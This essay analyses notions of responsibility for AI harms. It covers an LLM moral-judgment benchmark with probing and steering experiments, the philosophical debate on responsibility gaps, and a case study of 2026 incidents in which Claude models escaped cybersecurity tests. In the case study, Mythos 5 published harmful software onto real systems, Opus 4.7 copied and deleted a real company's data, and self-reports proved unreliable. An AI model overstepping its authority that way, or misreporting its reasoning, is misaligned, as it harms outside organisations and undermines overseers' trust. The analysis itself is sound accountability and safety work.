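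Two psychology experts answered the questions independently and agreed on 87% of them. The benchmark includes only those questions. Grok-4.3 did best, matching the experts' answer 58% of the time on average across the two kinds of question. It was also best at ranking the people in a story, with a correlation of 0.63 between its rankings and the experts' (1 would mean that they always agreed). Larger open-weight models generally did better than smaller ones. The 58% score is well below the experts' 87% agreement, even though the benchmark excludes the questions they disagreed on. But that score counts "medium" instead of "high" as completely wrong, so the ranking correlation gives a fairer idea of whether a model identified who had behaved worst.

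Most models chose the exact level more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked people more accurately by blame. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model can correctly rank the platoon leader above the general for blame without determining exactly how much his excuses or the seriousness of his conduct should count.

These scores do not show whether the models can separate all eight notions. For the responsibility questions, the experts had instructions to consider whether a person had contributed to the outcome, could have acted otherwise, had relevant knowledge or control, and had a relevant role or duty. A single answer therefore combines causal contribution, obligation and several conditions for blame. The general had authority over the strike and perhaps an obligation to check the buildings, while the soldier had the task of firing. If a model answers "medium" for both, we cannot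 tell whether it took these differences into account.

Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small models to see which factors influenced their judgments. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from this activity, to detect five factors: whether the person acted deliberately, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could prevent it, and had a duty to prevent it. In the three largest of these models, the probes detected deliberate action and duty with an accuracy approaching 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Foresight was harder to detect.

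A model might contain this information without using it, so the researchers also altered the model's internal activity. They pushed it in the direction that a probe associated with a factor, to see whether the model judged more harshly, and also in the opposite direction. They compared the results with those of random changes of the same size. Deliberate action and duty had the most consistent effects. In all five models, changing either factor in the middle-to-late layers shifted judgments of both responsibility and blame in the expected direction.

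In the two Qwen models, foresight had a significant effect on judgments of responsibility but not on judgments of blame. A philosopher would not expect this difference, since whether someone could foresee a harm normally matters at least as much to blame as to responsibility.

The result for duty may also be less impressive than it looks. In the stories from psychological research, a person's role determines whether they have a duty to prevent the harm. For instance, a parent has to supervise a child, and a manager an intern. A probe that only recognised supervisors could detect duty quite well in those stories. Strengthening that signal might also make a model judge people more harshly, even if the model had no separate representation of what a supervisor ought to do.

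## Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a case in which some notion of responsibility seems called for but nobody meets its conditions. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that learning machines will make such cases common. Du and Chen's language model judges named a culprit even in accidents for which nobody was responsible.

### Matthias's argument

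The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives on the basis of those facts.
2. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she is responsible if it behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
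3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so the manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. The operator often cannot control it either, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
5. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what the machine does, and it would be unjust to treat them as if they were.

Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts learn by trial and error where people will be waiting. One lift leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually minimise overall waiting time. But it could not have predicted this wait, and it could not have removed all such mistakes beforehand, because the lifts learn by making them.

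Programmers have less control over a neural network than over a conventional program, and less still if the network keeps learning in use. Someone who writes a conventional program chooses every instruction and can find and correct a mistake. A neural network's learned information is spread across numerical weights, and nobody can read it as a list of rules. If the network keeps learning in use, even a thorough test covers only the version that was tested.

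Responsibility normally requires less foresight than the argument assumes. The builder who left a trench unsupported did not know whether it would collapse, but he knew it might, which is enough to blame him. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against errors. Yet he also insists that learning machines are bound to make errors, so their manufacturers know that some will happen. In another of his examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, but a manufacturer that lets a robot change its gait around children can foresee collisions and limit its speed.

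Matthias acknowledges in a note that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". It is hard to see why, since the manufacturer did control the decision to sell the lifts.

Matthias's argument still works for harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and for risks that were worth taking and that people had reduced as far as they should. Du and Chen's proof about honest mistakes supports this for AI agents. Such cases also occur without learning machines. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

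### Which notions the argument affects

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. If his argument succeeds, it rules out blameworthiness and fault-based liability, but not strict liability, which doesn't require foresight of the particular harm.

It also leaves much of answerability in place. The lift manufacturer may be unable to explain why the lift did not go to the 34th floor, but it can explain why it sold a lift that learns by trial and error, how it tested the lift, and what it told the building's owner. Causal contribution is also clear, since people built the machine and switched it on. People still assign tasks and have the authority to decide whether to use it.

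The argument relies on a lack of skill, because nobody can steer the machine precisely enough. If "ought" implies "can", then nobody is obliged to prevent every error. But people can still test a machine, restrict what it may do and switch it off. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that unpredictability makes developers' duties more demanding, because they have to think harder than other designers about what could go wrong.

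### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four.

| Gap | What is lacking | Example | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An avoidable car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Blameworthiness |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis she reached with an AI system | Answerability |
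| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to the public | Contractors cannot or will not explain errors in a state's welfare software | Answerability for the use of public authority |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern | Obligation |

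They point out that a large bureaucracy can produce these gaps even without a machine that learns. AI adds to the problem by involving more people and by being hard to understand. This matters for current AI agents because many of them do not change their own weights while they work, yet their behaviour is still hard to predict. It depends on instructions, search results and messages from other agents that their developers never saw.

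Only the culpability gap clearly fits the definition of a responsibility gap given above. In the other three examples, somebody has the responsibility but fails to fulfil it. The manager has an obligation even if she doesn't believe she does. The doctor is answerable to her patient but has no good answer, so the hospital should give her a program she can question or stop relying on the current one. In the welfare case, authority has also shifted. Officials who met claimants used to exercise discretion, but much of it now lies with the programmers who turn the law into software. The public rarely sees these programmers' work, and someone has to make their choices open to question.

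Some philosophers think culpability gaps are acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as feasible and have protected each person who might be hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. The objection is fair, though some conduct is careless by any standard. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is to design the whole arrangement of people and machines so that it follows the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it.

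### The retribution gap

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) separates compensating a robot's victims from punishing someone for the harm. Strict liability, vicarious liability or a public fund can provide compensation, but none of these identifies anyone who deserves punishment, and Danaher argues that people will want someone who does.

Danaher cites evidence that every known society punishes wrongdoers and that people in experiments will punish those who break a group's norms, even at a cost to themselves. People also tend to base the punishment on how blameworthy the wrongdoer was rather than on what would deter others. As robots cause more harm, people will therefore look for someone to punish. But the robots will not deserve it, and their manufacturers usually won't either, because he thinks retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A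 developer who was merely careless could owe compensation and deserve some criticism without deserving punishment.

Danaher describes a mismatch between people's desire to punish someone and the absence of anyone who deserves it. If nobody deserves punishment, it is not unjust that nobody receives it, and he does not claim that the gap urgently needs filling. Not every case involving an autonomous machine will have such a gap, since a company may deserve punishment for releasing the machine recklessly. The danger is that people who want a culprit will blame whoever was most closely involved, even if that person does not deserve it.

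### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite fault, in which responsibility falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, this can happen by accident or by design.

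The fatal crash of Uber's test car in Tempe may be an example of a moral crumple zone, and Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, an extract from an Observer column, applies the term to it. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide over the death of Elaine Herzberg, but did not charge Uber. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The National Transportation Safety Board had found that the crash happened mainly because she was not paying attention, as Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* reports. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, the contributing factors listed by the board included Uber's inadequate safety procedures,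 its ineffective oversight of its drivers, and the state's weak supervision of testing.

Vasquez's task was to watch the road, and she could have done it. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI, argues that a person who lacked information is not blameworthy unless her own actions kept her from getting it. Vasquez kept herself uninformed by looking away from the road, so she seems to deserve some blame. But Uber deactivated the car's emergency braking and left its drivers largely unsupervised. If people treat her conviction as settling who was responsible for Herzberg's death, she takes Uber's share of the blame as well as her own.

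An AI agent's user can end up in a similar position. Suppose an agent asks an accountant to approve 200 actions a day, each described in a line of technical text. She soon approves them without reading, and one of them deletes a client's records. The log shows that she authorised the deletion, and her employer may conclude that it was her fault. Before agreeing, an evaluator should ask whether she had the time and information to notice the danger, and who decided that she should approve so many actions. Nyilasy and colleagues' loan experiments suggest that people will not ask these questions unprompted, since participants gave a human more of the responsibility when her teammate was an AI.

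### Taking responsibility

Davis examines seven arguments that technology or large organisations make it impossible to hold engineers responsible. He thinks all seven rest on the false assumption that the facts alone determine who is responsible, when people can also *take* responsibility.

The argument from many hands, named by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to identify who is morally responsible for the results. Davis replies that difficult does not mean impossible, and that more information often helps. The officials at least know how they themselves voted. A leader can also take responsibility without knowing what he contributed, as President Truman did when he said "The buck stops here". Sharing blame does not necessarily reduce each person's blame, although it may reduce how much each has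 to pay in compensation.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly distinguishes the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them had.

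This is right about the ferry, but many hands can also produce a real gap. Suppose ten teams build parts of an AI system and each leaves a small risk that is reasonable given what it knows about the others. The risks combine and someone dies. A full investigation might only confirm that no team did anything wrong. The investigators should then ask whether anyone had an obligation to check the combined risk and, if nobody did, whether the managers should have given someone that obligation.

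According to the argument from ignorance, engineers on a large project cannot be responsible for results they could not foresee. Davis answers that an engineer who doesn't understand what she is working on ought to find out. If she still could not have foreseen the harm, her ignorance frees her only from blame, and she must still explain what happened and help prevent it from happening again. This is a good reply to the claim that unpredictable technology removes all responsibility, but it concedes Matthias's point about blame.

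Taking responsibility works for some notions and not for others:

| Notion | Can someone take it on by volunteering? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes, if whoever assigns the work agrees | An engineer can offer to run the investigation |
| Authority | No | It has to come from someone who already has it |
| Skill | No | Volunteers have to learn it |
| Obligation | Yes | A promise can create one |
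| Answerability | Largely | A volunteer can promise an account, but may not know other people's reasons |
| Causal contribution | No | The past is fixed |
| Blameworthiness | Doubtful | Accepting blame is different from deserving it |
| Liability | Yes | Anyone with money can agree to pay |

Suppose a father tells a shopkeeper, "Blame me, not my daughter," after she steals a bracelet. He can pay for it and put up with the shopkeeper's anger. But if he brought her up well and knew nothing of the theft, the shopkeeper would be mistaken to think the father had done wrong. Even if his offer gives the shopkeeper permission to reproach him, as a defender of taking blame could say, it doesn't make the reproach true.

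Volunteering *before* the harm is different, because it creates an obligation that the volunteer can neglect. An engineer who agrees to monitor an AI agent and then ignores its warnings deserves blame. Tomašev and colleagues' "liability firebreaks" also rely on agreement in advance. They can ensure that somebody pays, provided that a person or company with enough money backs the agent, but they cannot ensure that anyone will deserve blame.

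Firms can also abuse such agreements. If a junior employee signs a form accepting responsibility for an agent's decisions but has no power to stop the agent, the employee can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for harm they could not prevent.

### Tigard's denial that there is a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard, who proposed "technological answerability", argues that technology has not created a responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new technological entities. He rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI because of such gaps and the optimists who want to bridge them.

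Several of the notions are plausibly flexible. Legislatures can move liability from drivers to insurers, professions can adopt new obligations, and companies can design programs that give better information to people who demand answers. Blameworthiness is less flexible, because programs would not deserve blame just because people started blaming them. Tigard's reply therefore closes a gap in blame only if AI systems can meet the conditions for blameworthiness, which current systems probably do not.

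### Kiener on too many candidates

Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) argues that harm from AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she didn't breach that obligation.

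He applies this to a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Shoemaker thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgment. Kiener replies that the driver would disrespect the child's parents if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. They may ask him to account for it even if they already know he was careful. Kiener supports this with Gardner's view that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Since the driver can no longer avoid the child, the next best thing is to answer to the parents.

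Suppose a self-driving car speeds up because Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather. It skids because Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads, and it crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener considers both Carol and Dan answerable, along with any testers, regulators and interface designers whose work contributed. He would not include someone whose faulty backup system never came into operation, even if it would have caused the crash had it done so.

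It is impractical to demand answers from everyone who is answerable, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that if someone suitably placed volunteers to take responsibility, others may single her out without injustice. She was already answerable, so she isn't creating responsibility from nothing.

The dilemma seems less severe than Kiener suggests, because authority and skill give us reasons to choose among the candidates. The executive who approved the car's release can explain why the company thought it safe, whereas Carol may be able to explain only her own software, so it isn't arbitrary to start with the executive. Kiener's list of candidates may also be too long. He assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system has an obligation to guard against its harms, which is plausible for Carol but less so for someone who labels photographs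 without knowing what they are for.

His view of who must answer is convincing, but it doesn't guarantee that those people can say very much. "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough from the lorry driver, but a patient who wants to know why a program diagnosed cancer needs more than that from her doctor.

Critics will say that a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that a lack of blame is a gap only if blame is needed, and that it may not be needed unless a fair system for demanding answers uncovers a fault. This seems right if everyone took proper care, because blaming them would be unjust. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry, however, that people who can regularly avoid blame will have less reason to be careful. Having to answer questions may not be enough incentive for a company that expects to have a good excuse. Liability can add to that incentive, even if nobody at the company would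 deserve blame.

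## Evaluating a single decision notion by notion

Even when nobody deserves blame for a harm, someone may have to explain it, pay for it or prevent another. An evaluator therefore has to make several findings about the same decision. Some findings depend on others, and knowing which ones do lets her make them in a sensible order.

### How the notions support one another

Vincent, who traced common disputes about responsibility to people mixing different notions, also worked out how the notions are connected. As Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher's blog, explains, she uses six concepts. Four of them (capacity, causal, role and liability responsibility) are close to Hart's senses, and virtue responsibility is being a responsible person. The sixth, outcome responsibility, is what we ascribe when we hold someone responsible for an event, as we hold a murderer responsible for a death. She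 links them in three steps:

1. Capacity bears on role and cause. What an agent is able to do determines which roles suit it, and an incapacity can excuse it.
2. Cause and role together support outcome responsibility. Most events have many causes, and an agent's duties give us a reason to single out that agent.
3. Outcome responsibility and virtue bear on liability. Being responsible for the outcome exposes a person to a burden such as punishment or damages, and the person's character affects how heavy it should be.

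Hart's captain was sane, so he was fit to have duties. The storms and his drinking may both have contributed to the wreck, but only he had a duty to protect the ship, so people hold him, not the weather, responsible for its loss. A court can then punish him or make him pay damages, and might punish him more heavily if he had been drunk on earlier voyages.

These steps require standards as well as facts. Vincent identifies three questions that need a standard: which incapacities excuse, which duties go with a role, and which burdens a responsible person should bear. A doctor can report how badly a defendant's memory is impaired, but not how much impairment should excuse him.

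Danaher finds the links plausible but wonders whether there are others. There probably are, since skill can help create an obligation, as it did for the doctor on the plane. Vincent's own links also have exceptions. A father who guarantees his daughter's rent is liable without being responsible for her failure to pay. Kenneth Parks lacked the capacity to control himself while asleep, but he still caused his mother-in-law's death. A kind driver who carelessly dents a car owes as much for the repair as a callous one, so the link between virtue and liability applies better to punishment than to compensation. An evaluator can use Vincent's scheme to decide what to ask next, but she shouldn't infer one finding from another without checking.

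*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* proposes stricter links between the notions. In its framework, someone can be legally liable or morally responsible only for what they helped to cause. Legal liability also requires a legal duty, and people deserve blame only if they fell short of a moral duty or standard. These conditions suit negligence, the form of civil liability the framework concentrates on, but not a guarantor's liability for someone else's debt.

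The conditions for blame are necessary but not sufficient, which matters to people who investigate accidents. NHS England advises investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think investigators can keep the causal analysis if they remember that causing a harm is only one condition of being to blame for it. The experiments on "cause" and "culprit" suggest that NHS England's worry is reasonable, so investigators should say explicitly that a person who caused a harm is not necessarily to blame for it.

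### Actor, sense and occurrence

Porter and colleagues analyse every claim about responsibility as "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and list what can fill each part.

| Part of the claim | Options |
|---|---|
| Actor | An AI system, an individual person or an institution |
| Sense of "responsible" | Causal, role, legal liability or moral |
| Occurrence | A decision, action or omission by an AI system; a decision, action or omission by a person or institution; or a consequence |

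Some combinations are invalid. For example, an AI system can be responsible only as a cause or as the bearer of a task. Legal liability applies only to consequences, because it requires harm to have occurred.

Specifying the occurrence for which someone is responsible prevents a common confusion. A firm that neglects a ship's cameras may be fully responsible for the dirty lenses but only partly responsible for a collision. Two people who agree about this can still seem to disagree if one is talking about the lenses and the other about the collision.

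Porter and colleagues apply the method to an invented accident at sea. A remote operator is steering a crewless cargo vessel from the shore and sees that it will hit a crewed ship. Before he can change course, he loses the connection and the vessel switches to autonomous operation. Its cameras are caked in salt because of poor maintenance, the rain is heavy, and the collision-avoidance system fails to classify the other ship in time. The other ship's crew expect the vessel to follow the rules for avoiding collisions. By the time they realise that it won't, they cannot get out of the way, and several of them die.

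The evaluator first picks the consequence she is interested in, here the fatal collision. She then draws a diagram of the causes and adds, in turn, each actor's role, legal liability and moral responsibility. (She could also start with roles, which suits planning better than investigating an accident.)

The operator did not send the order to turn, but he had no control over that omission, so it is not morally attributable to him. Porter and colleagues then ask whether he could have warned the other ship. If he could have and did not, he may be to blame for that separate omission. The vessel's owner could probably have foreseen that neglected cameras would make a collision more likely. The manufacturer judged the collision-avoidance system safe enough to install, but it is less clear whether the manufacturer should have expected this failure. The system's only task was to identify obstacles.

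The victims' families might sue over the cameras rather than the classifier, because tracing a classifier's failure to a particular company can be extremely complicated. Legal liability may therefore fall where fault is easiest to prove, even if it is greater elsewhere. Someone who reads only the judgment could wrongly conclude that the cameras were the main problem.

### Four incidents in 2026

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents, all in tests that the same partner built. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), names the partner as Irregular.

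In each test, a model received a fictional scenario and instructions to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could search. A mistake in the set-up had left the test connected to the internet. Neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

| Model | What it did | How it described the outside systems |
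|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Tried repeatedly to abandon an impossible task, could not, and entered an outside system | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Entered the systems of a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and copied and deleted data | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered one company's database | Simulated |
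| Internal research model | Entered an outside system after its target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company | Simulated, until it recognised the company |

This section evaluates Mythos 5's decision to publish the software because Anthropic is most concerned about that model. Mythos 5 considered the danger before publishing. It reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", and then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

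Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge the case. The victims can add little, since two of the first three affected organisations had not noticed anything, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the fourth incident emerged later because Anthropic's first review missed a batch of records. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to its records and staff for an investigation.

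### The eight findings

In the table, "established" means the published evidence supports the entry and nobody seriously contests it. "Disputed" means informed people disagree, and "unknown" means the published accounts do not settle the matter. The test staff are the people at Anthropic and Irregular who built and ran the test. A fuller evaluation would include a separate column for Irregular as a company.

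| Notion | Mythos 5 | Test staff | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Established: find the hidden data | Established: build and run the test. Unknown: who had to check the connection | Established: assess the model before release |
| Authority | Established: none over outside systems | Unknown: who could approve or stop a run | Established: over its own tests, but not over outside systems |
| Skill | Established: could recognise most signs of a real system when it saw them separately | Unknown | Established: could find such incidents once it looked |
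| Obligation | Disputed: whether it can have any | Unknown: who had to ensure that the test was sealed | Established: prevent its tests from harming outsiders |
| Answerability | Disputed | Unknown: which individuals must explain | Established |
| Causal contribution | Established | Established: left the connection open. Unknown: each person's part | Established: ran the model without adequate monitoring. Unknown: how much its training choices mattered |
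| Blameworthiness | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed |
| Liability | Established: none | Unknown | Disputed |

**Task and authority.** Anthropic is unsure whether the test's designers meant the model to publish software under the name it used, but thinks it plausible. If they did, publishing the software inside a simulation would have been part of the task. Even then, the model had no authority to run it on other organisations' computers, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular could grant that authority.

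**Skill.** When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the test without the preceding context, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. So it could interpret the evidence but rarely did so during the test. Anthropic's skill is easier to establish, because it began its review on 23 July and had found the first three incidents by the next day. This suggests that it could have caught them much earlier.

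**Answerability.** The model's stated reason for continuing was that nothing it touched was real. Anthropic tested this reason by replaying the episode from just before the model committed to publishing, with different evidence. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the model said in 88% of replays that the target might be real, up from about 11%. But it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, much as before. It gave up its original plan every time only when it was told outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

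The belief that everything was simulated therefore only partly explains the decision. The model seems to have been willing to act despite a serious chance of harming real people, which is what Anthropic means by calling it reckless. Its answers to direct questions were also unreliable. It admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when the question described the reply as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. An evaluator should check this model's account before accepting it, whether or not a model can owe anyone an answer.

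**Causal contribution.** The 15 systems would not have run the software if Mythos 5 had not published it, or if the staff had sealed the test. Publishing the software and leaving the test unsealed are therefore both but-for causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Anthropic also had to turn off the safeguards it ships with its public models, because they would have blocked the test at its opening instructions. A more useful omission to investigate is the lack of a live monitor that could have ended the run when the model reached the internet. Anthropic has since built one and reports that it reliably catches this behaviour.

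The causes also include a choice about training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of working around an obstacle. It released the version without them, partly because it worried that the exercises made the model lazy and partly because employees found the released version much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably made the model's behaviour worse, but nobody knows whether the version trained with them would have refused to publish the software.

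**Blameworthiness.** Mythos 5 arguably meets several of the conditions for blame, since it contributed to the harm, could have recognised the evidence, and could stop. When researchers reminded it which systems were in scope for the task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays, though only in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The dispute is over whether it is a moral agent. Anthropic writes that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail", but such a statement can set a standard for a product, as it might for a fuse, without implying that the product has duties.

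The case against Anthropic is that it let a model practise attacks for hours even though it had already seen milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in its models. By its own account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had also relied largely on a single layer of defence. In its favour, it believed that the test was sealed, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of internet access. The choice about training is more excusable than the weak defences, because at the time the released version did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs. An evaluator should judge the choice by that evidence, not by what happened later. She would also need to know what other developers did to seal such tests, and whether anyone at Anthropic had warned that one barrier was not enough.

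**Liability.** Mythos 5 owns nothing and cannot owe compensation. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an AI agent does the hacking, and notes that one part of the act has a recklessness standard. That part also requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation. It is hard to say who did, because the staff thought the test was closed and the model is not a legal person. The affected companies might have a better claim in negligence, if they can show that Anthropic or Irregular owed them a duty of care and that they suffered a loss the law recognises.

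### What one verdict would hide

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the main problem was the test and not the model's behaviour. In September it concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, although it still called the configuration error the immediate cause. An incident can have more than one explanation, so this need not be a reversal. In the table, the July account mostly concerns the causal contribution of the staff and the company. The September findings change what we should say about the model's skill and conduct, but the open connection remains just as much a cause.

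In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos draws the same lessons from this incident as from an earlier breach by OpenAI's models, which he had called more of a containment story than an attacker story. Focusing on containment is sensible for someone securing a network, but containing one test does not change what the model is disposed to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The configuration error was therefore necessary for the incident with the published software, but not for behaviour of this general kind.

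A single verdict of "misaligned" would also hide differences between the models. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Adding further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model engaged with the company's system in about two-thirds of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly reading without changing anything, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 mainly misjudged its authority, whereas Mythos 5 mainly misjudged the facts and how much risk to take. Clearer permissions would probably help more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

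The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to stop, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. It still should not have entered an outside system, in whatever sense a model "should" do anything, but whoever was meant to provide a working way to stop contributed to what followed.

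The column for the test staff is mostly "unknown", and a verdict on the model or the company would hide that. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports. Each company may have thought the other had checked the connection, or nobody may have been assigned to check it. Either would be a fault in how the companies assigned the work and would not justify blaming an individual who followed instructions. An investigator who wants to learn something new should start with these unknowns.

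### The objection that everyone can disown a part

A table like this may seem to give every party an excuse. The staff can say they only built the test they had agreed to, Anthropic can say the model chose to publish the software, and a defender of the model can say programs have no obligations. All three statements might be true, and a company whose database the model entered would still have nobody to complain to.

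However, each of these excuses addresses only one notion. The model's choice does not cancel Anthropic's obligation to keep its tests from harming outsiders, and the model's inability to pay is a reason to ask who can. Porter and colleagues intend their method to expose such evasions. Because they think AI systems cannot have moral duties, they reject any claim that a company has transferred its duties to one. They also warn of the "liability sink", the legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone. For example, a doctor who follows a program's bad advice may bear all the legal liability for it, partly because she is the easiest person to sue.

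Porter and colleagues add that moral responsibility and liability for what AI systems do must trace back to people and institutions, unless responsibility can "simply evaporate". This is too strong for blame, because some accidents leave a responsibility gap. Even then, people can have obligations and be answerable.

The objection is stronger when the party under suspicion writes the account. Anthropic could fill its column with tasks it performed well and say little about who should have checked the connection. An evaluator can make such selective reporting harder by considering every notion for every party, including parties the account barely mentions, and by reporting the blanks. She also needs evidence from someone else, which is why METR's investigation matters.

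In July Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A company can take on an obligation with such a statement, and Anthropic has begun to act on it. It now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is isolated, confirm that the task is possible, state which systems are in scope and monitor each run in real time. It also wants testers to instruct the model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access, which could turn out to be false. None of this settles whether Anthropic deserves blame for the earlier tests or owes anyone money, and Irregular's part in the mistake still needs investigating.

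### The objection that someone still has to decide

A manager, regulator or judge usually has to make one decision, and eight findings do not produce one by themselves. Often there is no need to combine them, because different decisions require different findings.

| Decision | Findings that matter most |
|---|---|
| Whether to compensate an affected company | Liability, which may depend on obligation and causal contribution |
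| Whether to discipline an employee | Task, obligation and blameworthiness |
| Who should check the next test | Authority, skill and obligation |
| Whether to retrain or restrict the model | Skill and causal contribution |
| Whom the affected companies should question | Answerability |

Some findings also act as thresholds. If an engineer did nothing wrong, the size of her causal contribution does not matter to blame. Audita's test for culpability treats breach of duty and causal contribution in this way. An evaluator who instead added scores for the two could condemn someone who was only extremely unlucky.

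Even so, some decisions require weighing the findings against one another. Porter and colleagues mention several measures of causal weight that philosophers have proposed, but do not choose one, and leave open whether a larger causal contribution should mean more liability or blame. No formula for combining all eight findings seems likely to satisfy everyone, because people disagree about how much each should count.

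Suppose two officials have to decide whether Anthropic may run such tests on its newer models. They accept every entry in the table, and they have the results of a simulation that Anthropic built to recreate the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. One official would allow the tests because the rate has more than halved and the new monitors should stop most of the remaining harm. The other would wait because a third is still a lot and the company was wrong about its safeguards before. Testing the monitors might settle part of this, since the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and may exaggerate how often it would occur. The officials would still disagree about how much risk a company may impose on outsiders who never agreed to the tests. If each had reported only a single score for Anthropic's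 "responsibility", they could not have seen where they disagreed.
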